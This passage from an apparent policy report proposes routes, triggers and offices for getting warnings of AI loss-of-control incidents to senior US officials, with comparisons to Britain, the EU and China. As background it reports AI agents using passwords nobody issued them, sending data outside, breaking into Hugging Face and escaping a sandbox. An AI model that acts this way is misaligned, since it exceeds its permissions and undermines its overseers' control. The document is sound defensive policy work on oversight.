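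Edelstein and colleagues think the over-reporting is worthwhile, because a missed outbreak would do much more damage than an unnecessary notice and countries send few notices anyway. An AI hotline may receive more reports than that. The researchers add that in real use officials would discard the weakest cases before applying the questions. The instrument was least reliable on whether an event was serious, where the investigator's answers matched the experts' about half the time, and whether it was unusual, where they matched 58% of the time.

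"Unusual" would be even harder to judge for AI, because events that surprise people one year can be routine the next. Drawing on Ortega's definition of an incident, officials could call an event unexpected if it contradicts a written claim by the developer, such as that its agents cannot obtain administrator passwords. The event in the engineer's report would clearly meet that test.

In the other study, *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested how officials use the questions by sending ten fictitious events to the national offices responsible for notification. Offices in 142 countries replied. The typical office identified four of the five events that an expert panel considered notifiable, but correctly ruled out only two of the four that the panel considered not notifiable. (The panel could not agree on the tenth.) Although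 the any-two rule is simple, 64% of the offices broke it at least once.

Breaking the rule seems to have done more good than harm. If every office had followed it strictly, the typical office would have cleared only one of the four harmless events and would not have been significantly better at catching the other events. This supports letting an experienced official overrule the questions, provided that the official writes down why. Offices that used the instrument more often agreed with the experts more, although frequency of use and national income together explained only 15% of the differences between countries. An AI office may see a real emergency only once in several years, so its staff would have to get most of their practice from invented reports like the engineer's.

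## By what route should a warning reach senior officials, and who should run it?

By mid-morning, the official who took the engineer's call knows that agents used a password nobody had given them and that a large transfer reached an outside account. This is enough to justify telling somebody senior, but the US government has not published whom to tell. The White House kept its August framework for testing models secret, so some officials may have a private list of contacts, but a hotline operator in another department may never have seen it.

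### Where a warning can stall today

The federal government has no publicly known hotline for AI emergencies. The engineer would probably contact CISA or the FBI, which both staff operations centres day and night. A CAISI analyst with an alarming test result would start elsewhere, but either warning would have to be passed on about five times before it reached the president's advisers. There is no official chart of the route, so the table below reconstructs it from public facts about these offices.

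| Handover | Where it can stall |
|---|---|
| 1. Hotline operator or CAISI analyst to a supervisor | The supervisor suspects a faulty backup or a badly built test, or has gone home |
| 2. Supervisor to the head of the agency | CAISI has no permanent head; at CISA or the FBI, the head may wait for certainty |
| 3. Agency to its department, or straight to the White House | CAISI answers to both, and each may assume that the other already knows |
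| 4. Department to the NSC staff, the national cyber director or the new AI task force | It is unclear which of them takes AI warnings; the sender may lack a clearance or a secure line |
| 5. Staff to the national security adviser or the White House chief of staff | The adviser has other crises and may not see why this one matters |

The third handover is confusing because responsibility for frontier models is split. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews of new models, which have already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CAISI belongs to the same department, but its staff now report informally to the White House. The NSC also has fewer people to receive an unfamiliar warning, because the administration cut its staff sharply in 2025.

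A warning can go unread even if it has a named recipient. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about the number of people of interest at Arizona flight schools. The former CISA head who proposed an AI risks council in the Oman Observer counts this memo among the missed signs of the 11 September attacks. The agent addressed it to managers at FBI headquarters, but the 9/11 Commission found that none of them saw it before the attacks. A sender therefore needs a person to confirm having read the warning.

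Security clearances can make it hard to bring related evidence together. The engineer's report is unclassified, but the evidence that would confirm it might be an intercepted message that the hotline operator isn't cleared to read. The intelligence analyst who has the message may not know that the engineer called. Background checks can take months, so the government would have to clear some hotline staff and a few people at each developer before an emergency. Intelligence agencies can also write a short version of a secret report that leaves out how they got the information.

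An agency head who waits for certainty may be acting sensibly in their own interest. A false alarm would embarrass the head, while the benefits of a justified warning go mostly to other people. Suppose the head values giving a justified warning only four times as much as avoiding that embarrassment. The threshold for acting is then 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. After one check, the engineer's report has an 8% chance of being real, so the head stays silent, even though a 1% chance was enough to justify a call for the government as a whole.

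Each extra handover makes a warning less likely to arrive in time. If each of the five handovers has an 80% chance of succeeding within the day, the warning has a 33% chance of arriving that day (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With two handovers, the chance is 64%. Nobody has measured the real rates, but removing a handover may be easier than making every official in the chain more reliable.

### Two fast routes that already exist

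American intelligence agencies have used CRITIC messages since 1958 to send information that may need the president's immediate attention. The system's designers aimed to get each message to the White House within ten minutes of somebody recognising the information's importance. A field station or watch centre can send one without first persuading several layers of headquarters, and can correct it later.

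The AI route could copy the CRITIC system's low starting point and short deadline, but it could not simply use the system itself. A CAISI analyst or a hotline operator has no access to it, and the agencies built it mainly for foreign threats such as an imminent attack, so a message about an American company's own AI agents would fit awkwardly.

A fast warning is also of little use if nobody is ready to act on it. In January 1968, the crew of the American spy ship USS Pueblo sent CRITIC messages as North Korean vessels closed in and seized it. The messages got through, but no American aircraft reached the ship in time.

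Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed in July 2016, deals with what happens after a serious cyber incident comes to light. It assigns three jobs in advance:

- The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the investigation and the pursuit of the attacker.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victim protect and repair its systems.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence work.

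Under Directive 41, a White House group coordinates policy, and the agencies can form a joint group to run the response to a significant incident. They did so in December 2020, after Russian hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to enter government networks. The agencies announced the group on 16 December, three days after SolarWinds disclosed the problem, but the hackers had begun distributing the tampered software in the spring. The directive helped officials divide the work once they knew about the attack, but it did not help them discover it sooner.

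The directive's definition of a cyber incident covers events that endanger computers, networks or the information on them. Theft of model weights would qualify, but a runaway in AI research probably would not if the agents stayed on machines they had permission to use. An official following the directive could therefore handle the engineer's report quite well but would have no instructions for the 2024 loss-of-control scenario.

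| | CRITIC messages | Directive 41 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | One person recognises urgent information | Agencies judge an incident to be significant |
| Target time | Ten minutes to the White House | No fixed time for forming the joint group |
| Who can use it | Mainly cleared intelligence staff | Federal agencies, with the affected company taking part |
| What happens next | The president's staff decide | Three agencies start work they already know is theirs |
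| What it lacks for AI | Access for civilian testers and hotlines | Any way to move an early, doubtful warning upwards |

### A workable route

An AI route could combine the fast start of a CRITIC message with the assigned roles of Directive 41. It would begin with a short list of triggers, so that a junior official does not have to decide alone whether an event is important enough. The operator or analyst would send a warning up if any of these applied:

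- Agents use credentials that nobody issued, or reach the internet from a test that the developer meant to isolate.
- A developer cannot stop a running system or cannot account for every copy of it.
- Somebody has credible evidence of a plan to copy a frontier model's weights, or of a transfer that may contain them.
- A test result crosses a level that officials agreed on in advance, including for a model that the developer uses only internally.
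- A developer does not answer an urgent question from the government within an hour.
- The operator or analyst is seriously worried for another reason and can explain it in two sentences.

The last item is vague, but loss of control may happen in a way the other items don't cover. The triggers determine only whether a warning is escalated. Officials would rate its severity separately.

The route centres on a duty officer, a named person who answers at any hour and has a named deputy. The time limits below are proposals, and the clock times run from the engineer's call at 09:10.

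| Step | Who acts | Limit | Done by | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the report and check the triggers | Hotline operator or CAISI analyst | 15 minutes | 09:25 | The log goes to the duty officer automatically |
| Confirm receipt and decide whether to send it up | Duty officer | 15 minutes | 09:40 | The deputy takes over |
| Tell the White House Situation Room and one named official there | Duty officer or deputy | 30 minutes | 10:10 | The operator or analyst may call the Situation Room |
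| Convene the agencies, ask for more evidence by a set time, or close the case | Named White House official | 60 minutes | 11:10 | The national security adviser gets the warning |

In this design, a warning moves up when somebody fails to respond, whereas under the present arrangements it stops. The duty officer and the other agencies keep checking the report during all four steps, so verification doesn't delay the warning. The sequence takes at most two hours, but it starts only when somebody calls, and in July nobody called before the break-in.

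Round-the-clock staffing makes a large difference to how soon someone sees a warning. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, or 8:03 a.m. in Washington. Staff working nine to five on weekdays would not have seen a message sent then for almost 25 hours. Those hours cover 40 of the week's 168, or 24%. Keeping one post staffed at all times takes at least 168 / 40 = 4.2 people, and in practice five or six to allow for holidays and illness.

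The White House official would also need protection from too many calls. In the earlier example of 2,000 reports a year, about two a week pass one check. The duty officer could send a short written note about each, and telephone only if the report also passed a second check or if options for responding might be lost within a day. The second check alone would lead to about one call a month.

#### The right to go over a superior's head

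Anyone who has logged a warning should be able to take it to the duty officer, or from there to the Situation Room, without a superior's permission. They would copy in their superior, who could add a dissenting note but not hold the warning back. The rule would protect the person who raised the warning from punishment unless they knew it was false.

Intelligence staff already have a similar bypass, but it is much too slow. Under a 1998 law, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. The bypass can also stall at the head of the agency, as it did in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president even though the inspector general had found it credible.

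Managers may object that a bypass encourages people to ignore them. They also have a legitimate reason to stop some warnings, since an experienced supervisor can often tell that a frightening log comes from a broken test. The supervisor can say so in the dissenting note, which goes to the person who decides. If one analyst sends up ten warnings in a month and the notes correctly explain all ten as false alarms, the supervisor has good grounds for retraining the analyst.

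#### A record of warnings that went no further

An official who decides not to pass on a warning should have to write down their name, the time, their reason and what new fact would change their mind. This could take three minutes. If the hotline received another report about the same developer a week later, the duty officer could look up the note and check whether that fact had appeared.

The former CISA head lists the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, among disasters that followed a clear warning. Engineers at a contractor had advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers reversed the advice. The commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch never learned of the original written recommendation. If the managers had been required to report their reason for the reversal to those officials,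 the officials would have known about the disagreement.

A duty to keep records could also make officials more defensive. An official who fears blame for missing an emergency may pass on every warning, and senior officials would then stop reading them. Reviewers should therefore count needless warnings as well as missed ones, and should not punish an official for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Egan, Michaels and Withers of the think tank CNAS recommended a mechanism for reviewing past incidents, and the same reviewers could read a sample of the warnings that officials closed.

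### What can the Super Intelligence Force do?

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

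No other body in the US government has better access to the president on AI than the White House's AI task force, but its powers are more modest. At its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026, the task force adopted a charter that gave it until 12 February 2027, or 120 days, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

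Michael's assignment matters most for warning. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, he is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early notice of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) and other problems. In the same week, the four leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan also reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

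The threat of consequences is vague because the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force relies on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". A company would not break any law by reporting late, but it might lose the administration's goodwill or federal contracts. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed that the government can put heavy pressure on a company without a new AI law.

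On 3 December, the task force and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set deadlines for four central goals of the accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) relays a Semafor report that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These measures may lead companies to notice more problems, but an auditor who reports to a company's board has not warned the government. It is unclear whether Michael's reporting system was working by then.

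Curi reports that Kupor and other officials think audits and direct reports to boards have serious implications under securities law, comparable to those of ordinary regulation. Shareholders might sue a director who ignored an auditor's finding. That risk could make companies more careful over a year or two, but it would do little to get a warning to senior officials the same morning.

The task force's members also disagree about its purpose. According to Curi, Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while Michael is among those wary of slowing development or reducing competition through regulation. Sceptics of regulation can still want a good warning system, and may even prefer one to licensing. But a warning whose obvious remedy was a pause would be harder for them to accept, so the duty officer should be able to send it to Wiles or the national security adviser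 as well as to the task force.

Clayton is the director of national intelligence, who normally coordinates agencies that focus on foreign intelligence, but now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton can connect a company's report to foreign intelligence better than almost anyone. But employees of an American company may hesitate to call a line that leads to the country's top intelligence official, and the law limits what the agencies may collect about them.

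The task force may settle some of this itself. Its recommendations will reportedly cover how companies report AI incidents and how the government responds to them (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Kupor told Curi that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among several agencies. A shared duty officer would then be even more useful, because a caller could not be expected to know which agency regulates which danger.

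### Which body should run the route?

Wasil and colleagues wanted a dedicated preparedness office. Wasil's earlier essay, *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, took the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy as a model. Congress created that office after COVID-19, placed it inside the Executive Office of the President and made it the president's principal adviser on pandemics. It clarifies which agency does what, holds drills and advises on cooperation with other countries. With an AI office in the same position, warnings would go through fewer handovers, and the office's broad remit could cover dangers that no existing agency is responsible for. Wasil noted that even under President Biden's AI order it was unclear which agency, if any, had to examine loss of control.

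The pandemic office also shows how weak such a position can be. The Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025, although the law that created it remained in force. Congress can create an office by law, but it cannot easily make a president staff it or listen to it. Wasil acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since scientists understand dangerous germs much better than frontier AI. The threats from AI are also more varied, so an AI office would need a wider range of specialists.

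*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, proposed using what the government already has. It recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and funding it adequately. A working group led jointly by the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate national security policy and report regularly to Congress. The paper also recommended that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements failed.

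This design puts technical judgement near the start of the route, where a hotline operator most needs it. CAISI's staff can recognise why a test result is alarming, whereas staff at a general crisis centre may not. But the proposal dates from before CAISI's upheavals of 2026, and CAISI is now better suited to advising the duty officer than to providing one. The working group's reports to Congress would still help, because legislators would learn how many warnings arrived and how long each took.

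Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an AI threat fusion centre, where government and industry would combine what they know. Hersman, who formerly led the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, called the June dispute over Anthropic's models a "pickup game" because the two sides had no shared facts or settled process and so invented rules as they went along. Hersman thinks the next dispute may well concern biology, where the government and companies have no established way to share information and much of the relevant threat intelligence is highly classified.

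A fusion centre would deal directly with the clearance problem. An intelligence analyst who had seen a foreign plan to steal weights could sit near a company specialist who knew which files were missing. But members could spend their time sharing information without anyone having to act on it, so the centre's staff would need to send urgent findings to a named official within a fixed time. The government would also have to decide whether a company's representatives could stay in the room while others assessed an incident at that company.

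Hersman also mentions a proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, to designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". A single point of contact could be much smaller than a centre and open sooner, perhaps inside an existing agency. Callers would know whom to telephone, and a state office such as Cal OES could send its reports there too. The contact point would not by itself give anyone the authority to act, so its value would depend on which officials had to answer its calls.

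The former CISA head's proposed risks council would bring together technical leaders from the AI companies and top intelligence and security officials every week. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign and openly available models. Their classified assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and raise the gravest risks with the president. The plan requires no new agency or law. It builds on CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competing companies already share threat information and plan defences with the government.

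A sign would wait three and a half days on average for the next weekly meeting, which is too slow for an engineer's call but about right for weaker signs. Such a council would have met about six times between OpenAI's first sighting of the message board in late May and the break-in on 11 July. If OpenAI had mentioned the sighting at any of those meetings, officials could have asked whether other developers had seen the same thing. But having the companies at the meetings creates a conflict of interest, because each would help judge its own incidents in front of its competitors.

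| Body | Access | Authority | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness office | Direct line to the president; depends on others for evidence | Can coordinate agencies; Congress could add powers | Fast once it learns of a danger | Part of the White House; a president can leave it empty |
| CAISI with a White House working group | Models, through agreements with developers | Leads other agencies but cannot command them | Slower, unless it gets a duty officer | Weaker since its staff began reporting to the White House |
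| AI threat fusion centre | Secret intelligence and company knowledge together | Little, unless it can oblige an official to respond | Fast if it has staff at all hours | Depends on its host and on the companies' role |
| Federal fusion point | Reports from agencies, states and companies | Very little of its own | Fast for directing a call | Depends on its host |
| Weekly risks council | Company experts and top security officials | One White House official can order tests and convene a response | Up to a week for routine signs | Companies help to judge their own incidents |
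| Super Intelligence Force | The president and the chief of staff | A nonbinding accord, backed by political pressure | Unclear until its reporting system exists | Reports to the White House; its 120 days end in February |

These proposals conflict less than they appear to, because they address different points on the route. The most practical arrangement is probably a duty desk at CISA, which already runs an operations centre around the clock and whose staff know many of the companies. CAISI would keep a specialist on call for the desk. The desk would send its warnings to one named White House official, as the former CISA head proposed, and a council would meet weekly to look for patterns among the weaker signs. Congress could later add a preparedness office to write plans.

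CISA has drawbacks too. It lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025, and its expertise is in cybersecurity. Hersman warns that cyber structures will not suit other kinds of misuse. The group formed under the June executive order, for instance, deals with software vulnerabilities, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The duty desk would therefore also need a biologist and an expert on AI research whom it could call. A new agency might have a better mix of skills, but creating one could take years, while the desk could open within months.

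### One route or several?

Sending all warnings to one central office makes it easier to connect them. Before the September 11 attacks, the Phoenix memo and other warning signs sat in different offices, and an official who had seen them together might have been much more worried than someone who read only one. A central office also gives callers one number to remember. But if there is only one route, a warning can stop with one official who is ill, misjudges it or gives in to political pressure.

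The earlier arithmetic shows how much a second route can help, and what limits it. Suppose that a route has three handovers, each with an 80% chance of success, so that a warning gets through 51% of the time. With two completely separate routes, at least one delivers the warning 76% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.8³)² ≈ 0.76

Now suppose that both routes end with the same person. The chance falls to about 70%:

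0.8 × (1 − (1 − 0.8²)²) ≈ 0.70

Adding more routes to that person cannot raise the chance above 80%. A second recipient at the top would therefore help more than extra hotlines. The national security adviser and the chief of staff could both receive urgent warnings, so that neither could block a warning alone.

When there are several routes, the same information can be counted more than once. If an engineer calls a hotline, tells an embedded assessor and writes to the California authorities, the White House may receive three warnings and treat them as separate confirmations. A shared log would prevent this if each report carried a number identifying the original source of the information. The best combination is probably many reporting routes, one log and at least two senior officials who can act. The log should be on a network that the developers' agents cannot reach.

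### How Britain, the European Union and China differ

Britain has a more settled route for warnings to reach its leaders, but has given less attention to sudden AI emergencies. Its government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment, publishes a shorter version and assigns each major risk to a lead department. In a crisis, ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR), and a National Situation Centre supplies them with data. The arrangements are much the same for a flood, an epidemic or a terrorist attack, so an official doesn't have to work out a new route for an unfamiliar danger.

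The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its researchers can send warnings through that department. But the government's public risk documents have treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that builds over years. Planners usually write detailed scenarios for acute risks, such as a power failure, and departments then prepare for them. If a loss of control developed within days, COBR could therefore hear of it quickly but find that no department had planned for it. The United States has more specialised proposals for AI but a less certain route for warnings to reach senior officials.

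Article 90 of the EU's AI Act gives a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts a formal right to warn the AI Office by sending a "qualified alert". The panel needs reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. After informing a board of national representatives, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and eventually require the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

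An expert on the panel doesn't work for the Commission or the company, so neither can order the expert to keep quiet. That is an advantage over the American proposals, most of which depend on people whom the president can dismiss. But the panel has to agree on a reasoned case, and the article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a qualified alert suits a danger that leaves weeks for action. The alert also goes to a regulator in Brussels, while national security remains the responsibility of the 27 member states. A faster warning would have to go through the EU's general crisis arrangements, including an emergency centre that the Commission staffs at all hours.

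China's leaders revised the national emergency response plan in early 2025 and included AI security among the dangers to prepare for. That April, Xi Jinping called for risk warning and emergency response systems for AI. Under rules on cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within an hour. In the most serious cases, the authority that receives the report must pass it to the national cyberspace and police authorities within half an hour.

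American and European reporting laws mostly set deadlines for companies but not for officials. The half-hour limit is a better model for escalation. But a deadline doesn't remove the fear of bringing bad news to a superior. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual diseases directly to national health authorities. Doctors still needed to feel safe using it, and when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan, local officials kept early cases out of the system.

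### Warning other governments

If the outside account in the engineer's report is on a server in another country, the duty officer may need help from that country's police within minutes. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty with about 80 parties, requires each party to keep a contact point open at all hours, which police can use to ask for data to be preserved quickly. Preserved data can serve as evidence later, but a preservation request doesn't necessarily stop somebody from downloading the files. China and Russia are not parties to the treaty.

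No treaty requires a government to warn others about an AI emergency. The government AI institutes of several countries, including Britain and the United States, have belonged to an international network since 2024, but it works mainly on testing methods. The closest model for a duty to warn is the one for nuclear accidents. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident of 26 April 1986 only two days later, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the radiation. Within months, governments agreed on an early-notification convention, which obliges a country to notify others at once of an accident that could send significant radiation across their borders.

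A similar rule for AI could apply when agents have escaped onto outside networks or when stolen weights might be in another country. It would be harder to enforce because neighbouring countries detected the radiation from Chernobyl, whereas an agent on a foreign server may look like an ordinary hacker. Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it, and a foreign government might have the same difficulty.

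Some warnings would also give away secrets. If the United States told China that an American company's AI research was running out of control, Chinese officials would learn how advanced the company was and might try to steal the model or speed up their own projects. They might also suspect a trick. But if they heard nothing and then found American AI agents on their networks, they could mistake an accident for an attack. Egan and colleagues recommend working with adversaries as well as allies on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen.

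Officials could reduce the conflict by preparing two kinds of notice. A protective notice would contain only what another country needs to defend itself, such as the addresses the agents are using, how they behave, when they escaped and whom to call. The duty officer could send it to a standing list of technical contacts without waiting for the president. The second kind would cover anything about a model's abilities or who was to blame, and it would go through the president's advisers. If the evidence pointed to theft by a foreign state, the duty officer would warn allies first and let those advisers decide whether to confront that state.

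Contacts between political leaders often fail when they are most needed. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Technical staff might keep talking during such a quarrel if both governments had agreed beforehand that a protective notice implied neither apology nor accusation.

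## How can advisers explain loss of control to officials new to it?

A warning can get from a hotline to the White House in an hour and still fail if the official who receives it doesn't see the threat. Wasil and colleagues feared this might happen when a senior official hears that a company's new model is very good at AI research. An accurate report therefore also has to explain why that skill matters. If the model makes research ten times faster, the company makes a year's progress in about five weeks, while the people who check the model's work read no faster than before.

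### Why the danger is hard to see

National security officials usually begin by asking who the enemy is. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 practitioners and experts to rank the threats that AI poses to the United States. Of these, 72% put adversaries' misuse of AI in their top three, while 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI systems. In a loss of control, there may be no adversary, and nobody may know what the system is trying to do.

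The early signs also look like ordinary software faults. Most of the time, an agent that ignores an instruction or finds a password probably has a bug.

Officials also cannot simply ask a developer to remove a model's dangerous abilities. Wasil and colleagues point out that the abilities that make a model valuable (planning, software engineering and original research) also make it dangerous if nobody controls it.

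Government planning is slow by comparison. US agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the money becomes available. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, and models will handle tasks 32 times as long as they could when the agency started preparing its budget.

### What officials already believe

The same survey is the best public evidence of what American national security officials think about loss of control. It was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey, sending 350 invitations through its professional networks and asking participants to suggest others. It offered $150 to each of the 111 people who finished. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government,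 with a median of ten years' service, and 93% had already dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75%; 87% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Whether reliable warning signs would precede AI with human-level ability in all domains | 39% confident, 39% sceptical; only 5% very confident |
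| Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
| Probability that AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most said less than 1% |
| Whether operators could detect and correct an agent that exceeded its limits | 48% said it depends entirely on implementation; 26% said it is difficult or impossible |

Some of the spread in the first row may come from the phrase "outside human control", which could cover both an agent that escapes for an afternoon and one that nobody can ever stop. Respondents gave much lower probabilities for catastrophe than for loss of control, so many probably had the milder kind in mind. An adviser who quotes the 33% to a senior official should explain this.

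The wording of summaries matters too. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) led with the lowest figure that nearly everyone accepted. The survey's own foreword instead overstated the result, saying that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is fewer than a third of the sample.

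The sample limits what the survey can show about government as a whole. People who worry about AI are more likely to be in the institute's networks and to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering its questions. The results combine current officials with former ones and some outside experts. Most respondents already knew the subject, so the survey reveals little about officials who have never thought about it. It also ended on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the break-in, so it can't show whether the news changed anyone's mind.

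The written comments are more useful to an adviser than the percentages. Several respondents complained that senior officials lack technical expertise and depend on companies to tell them what AI can do. One wrote of colleagues, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." Others thought leaders already worried too much about risk. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports a separate survey of foreign policy experts, who agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that could be coming.

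### What has the president said?

President Trump's public statements changed several times in the autumn of 2026, and not always in the same direction. On 13 September, he warned against slowing AI down and complained of "negative forces" making false predictions, but was not against some guardrails, according to *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026).

Trump was much more hostile the next day. Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’* (2026) reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) counts six posts that day, including one mocking the notion that "Robots will be marching into our Cities". Trump also took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

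By early October, the president had announced the accord with AI companies and the Super Intelligence Force. In November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quoted him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China.

On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Accounts of his next sentence differ. *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation". *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which relies on White House pool reports, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". Only the first version leaves room for strict American rules, so an adviser should check the recording before telling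 anyone what the policy is.

Throughout these weeks, Trump rejected talk of an AI takeover and any rule that might help China. But he accepted that particular companies could do harmful things and that the government could stop them. An adviser would therefore do better to begin with "AI agents at an American company took a password and sent files outside" than with a theory about the future of humanity. That opening presents the same facts without challenging a position the listener has already taken.

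Public posts do not reliably predict how a president would respond to a classified warning. They may affect junior officials more. An official who received an alarming report on 15 September would have had to decide whether to send it up to a leader who had just called the subject a hoax.

### Why do leaders hear warnings and not act?

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compared failed and successful warnings in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He argues that general warnings, such as "an attack is likely this year", rarely lead to action even when they are right. Warnings succeeded only when they were specific enough to act on and reached leaders who already took the threat seriously and trusted the people warning them.

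Dahl contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. In spring 1942, American codebreakers believed that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF", which they took to be Midway. To check, they had the base at Midway report a shortage of fresh water in a message the Japanese could read. They soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who trusted the intelligence staff, sent the American carriers to wait for the attack.

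Specific evidence of a loss of control over AI may arrive only hours before officials run out of options, which is too late to teach them what the evidence means. General briefings beforehand may not produce a decision, but they can make officials receptive to the specific warning when it comes. Quick tests like the one at Midway can then make a vague sign more specific.

### A chain of causes

A sceptical official can reasonably ask how a company gets from a helpful research tool to a disaster. If advisers break the answer into steps, the official can see which steps people have observed and which they only expect.

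| Link | Best evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developers hand research to AI agents | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help | Observed |
| Research speeds up as a result | METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, and guessed that AI caused most of it | Partly observed |
| People can no longer check what the systems do | The UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are getting harder to monitor | Partly observed |
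| Some systems act against their overseers' wishes | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Observed, mostly in tests |
| Nobody can regain control at a bearable cost | OpenAI did regain control in July | Not observed |
| The result is severe harm | None from a confirmed loss of control | Not observed; experts disagree |

The table makes it harder for an adviser to present the strong evidence for the first link as if it supported the last. It also shows the official what to ask about next.

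Some analysts put a probability on each link. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each of the six probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The third number is the chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Somebody who puts it at 80% instead of 40% gets a total of 10%, so two people can find that they disagree only about this step. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

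Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also mislead, because almost any event looks unlikely if an analyst divides it into enough steps, and the product leaves out other routes to the same harm. An adviser should use the chain mainly to find its weak links, and be wary of the final probability.

### Incidents and demonstrations

Most people find an incident easier to follow than a chart. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, warns against the "trend line trap", the hope that capability graphs will persuade officials who know little about computers. But it also lists incidents that Washington mostly ignored. In one, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Mythos Preview's escape from its sandbox was also reported, but deep in a 244-page document.

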